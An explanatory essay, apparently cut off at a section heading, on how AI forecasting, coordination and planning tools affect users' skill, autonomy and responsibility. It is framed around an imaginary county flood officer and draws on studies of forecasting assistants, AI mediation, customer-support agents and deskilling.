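# How AI decision-support tools affect human skill, autonomy and responsibility

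## What the tools do, and what skill, autonomy and responsibility mean here

AI decision-support tools are programs that inform, recommend or draft decisions that a person or group formally makes. Doctors use them to rank possible diagnoses, and some emergency offices are testing them to predict floods. Many current tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of the newest also use large language models, which produce text and can hold a conversation. Researchers disagree about whether the tools make users more capable or more dependent, whether the decisions remain theirs in practice, and who should be responsible when a decision turns out badly.

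Part of the disagreement is about what "skill", "autonomy" and "responsibility" mean. Each word covers several things, and a tool can improve one of them while damaging another that the same word covers.

### A flood officer and her three tools

An imaginary county has one river, three towns and a flood officer, who decides when to warn people, when to evacuate them and where they should go. Her tools are imaginary too, but most of what they do resembles something people have built or proposed.

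Her forecasting tool uses rainfall, river levels and the weather outlook to estimate the chance of future events. It might give a 30 per cent chance that the river tops the levee on Thursday. Google Research's *Our Models* describes a working system that uses precipitation and other weather and basin data to produce a range of possible river flows, with their probabilities, for each day of the coming week. If a user wants a single line on a chart, the system gives the median of that range. The model puts the chance of a higher flow at 50 per cent, so an officer who reads the line as a maximum will prepare for too little. Local systems can be more detailed. Louisiana State University researchers are testing one in Ascension Parish that draws on more than 30 parish facilities, including flood gates, pumps and rain gauges, and predicts stream levels up to 24 hours ahead, according to Business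 Report's *How Ascension Parish became LSU's living lab for AI flood forecasting*. The officer still has to decide for herself how large a chance of flooding justifies emptying a town, by weighing the harm of a needless evacuation against the harm of a late one.

Her coordination tool helps several parties find, reach or monitor an agreement. The three towns have shelters of different sizes, and each would rather keep its own beds free. The tool privately asks each town's representative about beds, staff and conditions, proposes a split of the places, collects objections and revises the proposal until all three accept it or give up. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, outlines the parts of such a system. They include a facilitator that proposes next steps for people to "approve or complain"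 about, software delegates that bargain through a neutral mediator, and monitoring systems that check whether the parties keep a deal without exposing their secrets. These are designs, and Forethought concedes that high-stakes negotiation needs security that does not yet exist, and that a party will sometimes gain by misrepresenting its position to the mediator. A town that understates its spare beds may get a better deal, and the officer may know that town well enough to suspect it. She and the towns still have to judge whether the figures are honest and the split is fair, and decide whether to sign.

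The officer's planning tool proposes a sequence of actions towards a goal. It uses the forecast, the shelter agreement, a road map, the number of buses and any priorities she types in, such as moving the nursing home first. It produces a timetable of when each street's residents leave, by which road and for which shelter, along with the text of the public warning. The officer's part is to check the assumptions, change what she dislikes and sign the plan. NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026) describes a narrower tool that predicts which neighbourhoods search and rescue teams should put first after a hurricane. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a more ambitious one, "scenario planning on tap", which would let people explore the likely results of the actions open to them.

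Each tool's output becomes the next tool's input. A 30 per cent chance on Thursday becomes a specific number of beds, then a bus scheduled for six on Wednesday evening, and each step makes the uncertainty in the original figure harder to see.

### How much of the judgement a tool takes over

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. A version in SKYbrary, an aviation-safety library, starts with a computer that offers no help, moves to one that suggests, ranks or recommends options, and ends with one that carries out its recommendation if the human approves. The version in PetroWiki, a petroleum engineers' reference site, goes on to a computer that acts unless the human disapproves. Four levels are enough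 for the flood office.

| Form of help | What the tool does | What remains for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Shows the odds of a flood for each day | Deciding what the odds call for, and everything after that |
| Recommending | Ranks five neighbourhoods and proposes which to evacuate first | Comparing the proposal with the alternatives |
| Drafting the whole decision | Writes the full plan, with routes, times and the warning text | Reading, editing and signing |
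| Acting unless stopped | Sends the warning at a set hour unless she cancels it | Noticing in time that something is wrong |

The bottom row stretches the term "decision support", since the tool sends the warning unless the officer objects. On a quiet day, when she has time to respond, this hardly differs from waiting for her approval. But if she is on the phone to the hospital and doesn't respond, the warning still goes out, whereas a tool that needed her approval would not send it.

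Tools that draft work for a user differ in how much control they leave the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (programs that carry out actions as well as answer questions) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can edit the draft plan directly and take over any part of the work. A consultant may only be able to comment on the plan, which the program then rewrites. The paper treats the user's role as a design decision, separate from how capable the program is, because a developer can make even a very capable program stop and ask before each step.

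The ranking measures how much of the judging the software does, which is only loosely related to how much power the officer has lost. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants designs that score high on both. Software that drafts a plan in seconds, shows every assumption behind it and lets the officer redraw any route might do both, but it will still change her work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, point out that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. An officer who receives a finished draft checks a plan instead of making one, and she can make different kinds of mistakes when checking.

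Human oversight means that a person reviews a tool's output and can reject it. Honolulu's emergency managers have promised it for a flood-detection system they hope to pilot by next June. "There will always, always be a human element to this," their director, Randal Collins, told the city council, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier* (2026). Such a promise settles who reviews the output, but not how much that person can see or how long they have to look.

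### Skill, with the tool and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does with the tool, and unaided performance is how well the same person does without it. The two can move in opposite directions, so one can't substitute for the other. Suppose the officer's evacuation times are off by one hour with her planning tool and three hours without it, and five years later they are off by half an hour with it and six hours without it. Her county is then safer when the tool works but less safe when the power fails. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, makes the same distinction for doctors and proposes testing them periodically with the AI off because success with assistance doesn't reliably show what a doctor has learned.

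Deskilling is losing a skill through using it less. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. The flood officer planned evacuations by hand for ten years and could lose that skill. Her deputy joined after the county bought the software and may never gain it. To show deskilling, a researcher can compare the officer with her own earlier self. To show never-skilling, the researcher has to compare the deputy with people who trained without the tool, because the deputy had no earlier skill to measure. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) adds mis-skilling, which is acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. For example, the deputy may plan fluently but have learned from the software to keep the river road open too long.

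A lapse of attention is different from deskilling. At three in the morning, the officer may approve a route that she would have rejected at noon. If she plans as well as ever without the tool after a night's sleep, she has lost no skill. But many such nights could lead to deskilling if approving plans is her only practice.

Some lapses follow a pattern that researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output, or its silence, against other available evidence. It produces errors of acceptance and errors of omission:

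- **Acceptance.** The forecast puts the crest below the bridge. A road crew phones to report water on the deck, and the officer keeps the bridge on the evacuation route anyway.
- **Omission.** The tool raises no alert for a side creek. The officer sends nobody to look, although a rain gauge on the same screen has recorded a cloudburst upstream.

The definition requires contrary evidence. If nobody had phoned and the gauge had shown no rain, it would have been reasonable for her to rely on the tool, even though it was wrong.

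### Autonomy, for one person and for three towns

In their paper, Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the extent to which a program works without its user. A person's autonomy is her ability to form her own aims and judgements and act on them.

Autonomy and skill can change independently. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, reviews the literature on doctors and distinguishes skills fading through disuse from a worry about "cognitive autonomy", that doctors will come to validate what the software produces instead of judging for themselves. The flood officer could be fully able to work without the software but still have to justify in writing each departure from its draft. She would keep her skill, but her judgement would have little influence. An officer who is poor at logistics can depend heavily on the software and still keep a good deal of autonomy if she tells it her priorities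 and rejects plans that ignore them.

A group's autonomy is its ability to form shared aims and judgements and act on them. For the three towns, this requires more than each town's consent. Suppose that the coordination tool fills the shelters by cost per bed, and that each town looks only at its own share and accepts. Each has acted freely, but the aim came from the software, because the towns never considered together whether cost was the right criterion or whether keeping neighbours in the same building mattered more. A different design could make the agreement more the towns' own, for instance by giving the smallest town a private channel for objections it would not raise in front of the largest.

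### Who is responsible, and in which sense

Suppose an evacuation goes wrong. A river gauge has failed and keeps sending its last normal reading, so the forecast puts the crest too low. The planning tool routes a bus over a low bridge, and the officer signs the plan. Floodwater traps the bus and injures two passengers. The county manager had known for a week that the gauge was broken and had told nobody.

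*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a list of the senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The widest is causal responsibility. By the paper's test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. The dead gauge, the forecast, the officer's signature, the manager's silence and the rain are all causes by this test. We can infer very little about blame from the fact that something is a cause, and on the paper's account, software can be a cause without being something anyone could rightly blame or sue.

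Felt responsibility, which is not on their list, is how much a person sees an outcome as her own doing. The officer may feel little of it because the software chose the road. The bus driver may lie awake for months feeling responsible, despite only having followed the timetable. These feelings have real effects, but they do not show who was at fault.

Answerability is the duty and ability to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. The passengers can ask the officer why the bus took the bridge, and her post obliges her to reply, but she may not be able to justify the choice. If she can say only that the planning tool proposed it, she has told them what happened without giving a reason for it. Porter and colleagues describe a related idea, moral attributability. Someone is the author of an outcome, and others may rightly ask for her reasons, if she was a cause of it, acted voluntarily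 and without undue pressure, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

To be blameworthy, a person must also have fallen short of a duty or of a standard that others could reasonably expect her to meet. If the officer checked everything a careful officer could have checked in the time available, she owes the passengers an explanation but deserves no blame. The manager who kept quiet about the gauge deserves blame.

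Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and harm caused by the breach, and an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence. The county may therefore have to pay for its manager's silence, unless local law shields public bodies from such claims. In this example, the driver feels responsible, the officer has to explain, the manager is to blame and the county may be liable. If the same harm had occurred without the manager's silence, everybody would have behaved reasonably, and some philosophers would see a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although nobody meets the conditions.

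### The views and the disputed questions

Advocates argue that the tools make people and groups more capable by teaching users and helping them make better decisions. Critics argue that the tools erode the skills people need to use them safely. This worry goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automation deprives operators of the practice they need for when it fails. Others accept that people will lose skills but deny that every loss matters. Philosophers disagree about whether AI advice can leave nobody responsible or only makes it harder to identify who is.

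Several of these disputes depend on factual questions. Do people's unaided skills decline when they use the tools, and do those skills recover? Can the people who review a tool's output still catch its errors? Do they feel less responsible for the outcome, and do they bear less of the blame and the consequences? When many people use the same tool, do their choices become less varied? Two practical questions depend on the answers: which designs keep the benefits without the losses, and whether organisations, developers and lawmakers will choose them.

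## The case that the tools make people and groups more capable

Most of the experiments that support the case for decision-support tools tested only decisions people made while using the tool. That evidence is strongest for forecasting and coordination and weaker for planning.

### Forecasting with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed the forecasts of 991 people. In November 2023, these participants predicted six quantities for the end of December, so they could not look up the answers. The questions included how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, how many roubles a dollar would buy, and how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on New Year's Eve.

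Participants each had a chatbot open, which the researchers assigned at random, and had to use it at least once. Some got GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest language models, with instructions to behave like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The instructions were to start from how often similar things had happened before, adjust for what was different this time, and give a range. Others got the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect past frequencies. The control group got an older, much weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all.

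People with the good assistant made errors 24 per cent smaller than the control group's, and people with the deliberately poor one made errors 28 per cent smaller. The difference between the two assistants was too small to distinguish from chance. This is odd because the poor assistant's own predictions were further off than the good one's on all six questions. It overestimated the Mediterranean arrivals by 471 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the good one.

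Part of this is due to one question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a very large number that measures the network's computing power. Many participants guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, and the poor assistant's inflated figures pushed its users closer to the truth. Without that question, the gain was 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the poor one. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so these figures are less reliable than those from the planned analysis.

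Even on those figures, a bad adviser was better than one that refused to give a number. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with the chatbot made people deliberate more. But people may simply have benefited from being given a number. Someone with no idea how many planes fly on New Year's Eve gains a lot from any figure of roughly the right size, and the control group's chatbot wouldn't supply one. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about the mechanism. The difference matters to the flood officer when her forecasting tool is down, because she might keep some of the improvement if arguing with the tool made her reason better, but not if she only copied its number.

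The trial provided no evidence that weak forecasters gain most, a pattern found in earlier studies of consultants, programmers and office workers. It also provided no consistent evidence that the assistants made a crowd's combined forecast worse. Every participant had a chatbot, so the 24 per cent gain is relative to people with a weak assistant and may differ from the gain over people working alone.

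A smaller study in Berkeley, California, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), covers 78 people in teams of three, with 14 of the 26 teams using a language model. Its author sorted the model's users into those who adopted its answer, those who used it to check a guess they had already made, and those who worked back and forth with it. The main conclusion is that users' own knowledge and ability predicted accuracy, while the model's benchmark scores did not. However, ability and style of use were correlated in this sample, so the study can't show whether teaching the officer to work back and forth with her tool would improve her forecasts.

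### AI forecasters against people in 2026

When Schoenegger and colleagues ran their trial, good human forecasters were clearly better than language models, but the gap then narrowed quickly. Researchers usually measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier report on the institute's ForecastBench test, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

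By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and accounts for the time since then with a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with old human forecasts. The human forecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise constantly. Good Judgment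 also suspects that some systems copy prediction markets. When GPT-4.5 could see market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and a tool that repeats those prices adds little for anyone who can already see them.

Live contests avoid the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly pits a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI forecasters (bots) on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score relative to the professionals', where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

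| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was fair in 2025 but does not describe the two seasons of 2026. The best people still have an edge over individual bots, and four professionals finished above every bot in the summer contest. In the separate Metaculus Cup, which ended in September 2026 and drew hundreds of entrants, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup's entrants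 are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and it runs for only four months. Together, the results suggest that AI systems are roughly as good as very good human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers.

For a county flood officer, the price of an AI forecast may matter more than whether it is as accurate as one from human superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times, a superforecaster forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The officer would never have hired superforecasters to estimate whether a strike will leave her without bus drivers on Thursday. The AI gives her an ability her office never had, so she has no old skill to lose.

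But many of her questions are conditional, such as what will happen if she closes the river road at noon, and the contests do not test such questions well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below top superforecasters. A good conditional forecast can also mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Counties that evacuate early may suffer more flood damage than counties that don't, because officers evacuate early when the river looks worst. A tool could predict that pattern correctly, but its forecast would not show that evacuation causes damage.

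Parity also complicates the claim that forecasting tools make *people* more capable, since the county's forecasts could keep improving while the officer contributes less and less to them. Schoenegger and colleagues note that a human partner could make a key difference to a chess computer's play between about 1994 and 2004, after which computers became much stronger than people. They expect the human contribution to forecasting to fade too if AI systems outperform people at most of the skills involved. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that top human forecasters already use AI, and that the open question is how much human supervision the systems still need.

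### A mediator that drafts common ground

With coordination tools, people cannot drop out so easily, because an agreement needs their consent. The main experimental evidence comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like a mediator who talks to each side privately before proposing something that all of them might accept:

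1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model compares each person's paragraph with the candidates and predicts how that person would rank them.
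4. The program counts these predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election. Its counting rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
5. The members rank the leading statements themselves, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The program drafts and selects again, now using the criticisms. The members rank the revised statements and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

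A round takes about 15 minutes. In the three main sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To check that this wasn't just because people like whatever they see last or have worked on longest, the researchers ran a further experiment in which one version of the program ignored the criticisms. People still preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account.

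The researchers also compared the program with amateur human mediators. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member wrote the group's statement, after some training and with a bonus promised for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the program's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage. Outside judges found the program's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

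The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group for and against a proposal, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person in a group of five joining the majority in one of every five discussions. When other groups only read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator, their agreement did not change. But an exploratory analysis found a similar shift in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the program's. The benefit may therefore come from private mediation in general, which software can provide in seconds and to far more groups than human mediators could serve.

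Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the program's statements gave to each side, which bears on the worry that it wins approval by favouring the majority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average and had 29 per cent of the weight in the first drafts. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 36 per cent. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

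The same team repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, agreement within groups rose again. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. This version left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that a citizens' assembly usually includes, so it shows that people came closer together but not that they became better informed. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, warns that if the model that predicts people's rankings misreads those who write in non-standard English, the election inside the program will favour people who express themselves in the expected way.

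The three towns have a harder problem than the groups in the experiments, who were agreeing on a statement and didn't have to give up anything if it went against them. A town that accepts a shelter plan may have to house 200 strangers. The experiments make it plausible that a program could find a wording that all three towns will sign and that gives the smallest town more say than it would get in an open meeting. We can't learn from them how well the method works when a town has a reason to lie about its beds.

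### Preventing catastrophic mistakes

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make a much larger claim for these tools in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They think rapid AI progress is the greatest source of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, and that some AI applications could help people avoid the worst mistakes.

The case for these tools starts from the observation that people handle new dangers better when they can see them coming and have good ideas about what to do. Forecasting tools could help with that. If the tools had strong track records, rival parties might also come to trust the same forecast and stop arguing from different expectations. But seeing a danger is not enough when each party does better by ignoring it. Companies or countries may all prefer a slower and safer pace of AI development, yet each may race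 because it expects the others to. Negotiation tools could search for deals that busy negotiators would miss. Sometimes everyone wants a deal and only a lack of trust prevents it, and verification tools could supply that trust.

The argument also depends on timing. Markets will eventually produce most useful tools, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that getting a protective tool even a few months sooner could matter if it then arrives before the danger. One group can speed up a helpful tool's development by collecting training data or building good tests for it, whereas delaying a harmful technology more often requires many parties to agree.

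This is a case for better collective decisions, and it could hold even if no individual became more skilled. It is weaker for mistakes people make knowingly, since a leader with an accurate forecast and a workable deal can still reject both. The two writers acknowledge that better coordination can also serve bad aims. Small cliques could use the tools to take and keep power, and tools for making binding commitments could help someone extort others with credible threats or lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them.

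In its later designs for coordination tools, Forethought responds to that danger by looking for versions that help defenders more than attackers. Besides the facilitators and negotiating delegates in the flood officer's tool, the designs include cheap automated arbitration. Two towns that dispute who should pay for damage to a school gym could submit their evidence to a neutral program, receive a reasoned decision, and appeal to a human for a higher fee. Another design would help citizens monitor their institutions in detail without exposing sensitive information. Forethought considers fast facilitation "fairly feasible" and points to the Habermas Machine as a working example. It is more cautious about arbitration because current systems can't handle conflicting evidence about what happened. It also suggests that people start with decisions as minor as the temperature of an office. The evidence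 for the larger argument therefore consists of small experiments on opinion statements, plus reasons to expect that the method will extend to harder cases.

### Planning with a drafted plan

The evidence for planning tools is more limited. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent that drafted a step-by-step plan for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people could take part in the planning and whether they took part in the execution. People and the agent worked well together when the plan was good and people stayed involved while the agent carried it out. But people also trusted wrong plans that looked plausible.

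All the participants had the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have planned worse alone. It supports the more limited hope that the flood officer may get good results from a drafted evacuation plan if the draft is sound and she follows its execution street by street, with the power to stop a bus.

### Skill that remains when the tool is off

Critics can accept all these results and still object that they measure only how well people perform with a tool's help. A calculator, for example, improves almost anyone's answers to long division problems without teaching them how to do long division.

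*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. During text conversations with customers, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations to reproduce what the most successful agents did. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

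The assistant sometimes failed, which let the researchers measure how agents performed without suggestions. During these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled conversations faster than they had before it was introduced. The improvement was larger among agents who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely. These agents should have struggled most if following suggestions simply replaced thinking.

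The result refutes the strongest version of the objection, that help from a tool never turns into skill, but it doesn't show that help usually does. The outage comparison measured how quickly agents worked, which is only part of doing the job well. The outages also interrupted a period of regular use, so the comparison doesn't show what agents would remember after a year without the assistant. And customer support suits learning unusually well, because an agent has many similar conversations every day, sees at once whether a reply satisfied the customer, and can pick up a good phrase by reading it. The flood officer might face one serious flood in five years, and if nobody drowns she may never learn whether her plan was good or she was lucky. Her deputy could learn useful habits from the planning tool, as a new support agent can from the assistant, if the office gave him enough flood exercises.

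*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional players of the board game Go made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used a Go program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning with the chance after the program's preferred move. These players were already experts, yet their decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared, beginning with AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, and those new moves became better, though whether shared tools eventually make choices more alike is a separate question.

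Professionals are not supposed to consult a program during a match, so this too is evidence about unaided performance. It is weaker than the outage result in that almost all players gained access to the programs at about the same time, leaving no comparable group without them. Some of the improvement may also be memorised opening moves. The study is still useful because the players made their own decisions in matches and studied the program's alternatives before and afterwards. An experiment with school pupils and an AI tutor also suggests that the form of the help affects what people retain. The officer could do something similar every winter by planning an evacuation for an old flood herself, comparing her plan with the tool's, and working out why they differ. This would give her much more practice than approving a finished draft at two in the morning.

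## The case that the tools weaken the skills they depend on

A person who reviews an AI tool's output needs skills of her own. The flood officer can't reject a bad evacuation plan unless she knows what a good one looks like. Critics argue that using such tools gradually weakens those skills, even while results improve. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made an earlier version of this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, and later writers have extended it to offices, hospitals and whole societies.

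### Why the hard cases get harder

Designers often automate a process because they think its operators are slow and unreliable. But they can only automate what they know how to specify, so the operators are left with the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Operators used to learn how to handle failures by running the process every day, and automation takes away that practice.

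Bainbridge argues that a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when she has to take over from an automated system, because the skill of controlling a process fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. The operator will also be taking over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary shift. She may also know little about the current state of the plant, whereas operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

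Suppose the planning tool handles forty ordinary floods over five years, and the officer approves its plans. Then two rivers crest on the same night, a gauge fails, and the tool's timetable sends buses down a road that is already under water. The county kept a human officer for nights like this one, but she has not practiced planning since the tool arrived.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about machines that control a process themselves, whereas the officer's tools only give advice. But she also considered computers that advise, and expected people who follow their advice to react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and to get no practice in thinking the problem through. Her paper is a five-page argument that draws on other researchers' experiments. It makes a loss of skill plausible but doesn't measure how much skill anyone lost, or how quickly.

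### How skill fades

People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. The officer may still know that the nursing home takes an hour to empty, but after years of approving plans she may not think of it when she needs to.

Practice also teaches people less when they can't see whether their own judgement was right. When the officer planned by hand, a traffic jam on the river road showed her that she had misjudged it. If the tool chose the road, the jam shows her the tool's mistake, and she may never learn what she would have chosen. Germenis finds the same concern in the medical literature, that doctors who delegate a task lose chances to repeat it, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they have learned.

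Watching a reliable tool is a poor substitute for practice because attention fades. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Adding an alarm doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An officer whose attention drifts learns little from the floods she is supposed to be watching.

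People who are used to having help may also try less hard without it. The evidence for this is thin. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study of Polish doctors who, after they began working with AI, found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it. The researchers think that continuous exposure to such tools can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused". That would explain the decline, but so could other causes. By contrast, Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. She thought that knowing they can take over makes the job more tolerable for operators, since it is otherwise boring yet carries great responsibility.

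A person may not realise she is losing a skill, because her results with the tool remain good. The officer sees one evacuation after another go well and can't easily separate her own contribution from the software's. If she overestimates her skill, she won't ask for training, and she may take over too confidently when the tool fails. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Those operators also have the least reason to notice that they need training.

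### The junior work that trains experts

The officer at least learned to plan by hand, which her deputy never did. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A county that relies on such an officer could see good results for twenty years and discover the problem only when she retires.

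Junior work is often routine, which makes it attractive to automate. A trainee in the flood office might phone the bus company, check which roads flood first and draft a plan for one small street. A program can do most of this in seconds, but doing the work would have taught the trainee which figures to doubt. Beginners also learn by working alongside experts, who know many things they have never written down. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, summarise a model by Enrique Ide in which firms that automate entry-level tasks can reduce long-term growth by interrupting this transfer of knowledge. Firms have an incentive to automate these tasks because they save money at once, while the shortage of experts appears years later and perhaps at another firm.

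An experiment by the AI company Anthropic, also described in Scientific American, suggests that people may learn less from a task when an AI assistant helps them complete it. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill people most need when reviewing AI-written code. One task and one quiz can't show what happens over a whole apprenticeship, during which people might learn more as they get used to an assistant, or fall further behind.

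### A simple model of skill

A small model can illustrate how practice and decay might balance out. Its numbers are invented. Let S be the officer's unaided skill, from 0 for none to 1 for the best she could be, and let p be the share of cases she handles without the tool. Each unaided case closes a fraction g of the gap between her skill and 1. Each case that the tool handles costs her a fraction d of the skill she has. The average change in her skill per case is therefore:

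gp(1 − S) − d(1 − p)S

Her skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

S = gp / (gp + d(1 − p))

Suppose that g is 0.10 and d is 0.02.

| Share of cases she handles herself | Skill at which she settles |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1.00 |
| 50 per cent | 0.83 |
| 20 per cent | 0.56 |
| 10 per cent | 0.36 |
| None | 0 |

The officer loses little skill when she hands over the first half of her cases, but nearly three times as much when her own share falls from half to a tenth. A county that saw no great harm from using the tool for half its floods could therefore be wrong to expect the same at 90 per cent. The decline is also slow enough to miss. After 24 cases at the new rate, or three years in a county with eight floods a year, she is only halfway to her new skill level. If a very difficult night requires a skill of 0.7, she has to handle about 32 per cent of cases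 herself to be ready for it.

The model simplifies a lot. It represents skill as a single number, so the officer can't forget how to schedule buses while remaining good at reading the river. It also assumes that the time between cases makes no difference and that every case teaches the same amount, although a severe flood probably teaches more than a minor one. A veteran and a beginner who use the tool equally often end up at the same level. Finally, p stays fixed, but an officer who felt her skill slipping might hand more cases to the tool and so lose skill faster.

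The calculation's most important omission is any learning by the officer from the cases the tool handles. Customer support agents with an AI assistant worked faster than before even during its outages, so they had evidently learned something from it. If each aided case taught the officer a fifth as much as an unaided one, her skill would settle at 0.61 instead of 0.36 while she handled a tenth of cases herself. Much of the disagreement between advocates and critics is therefore about how much people learn while they use a tool, which researchers can measure.

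### An accounting firm that replaced its software

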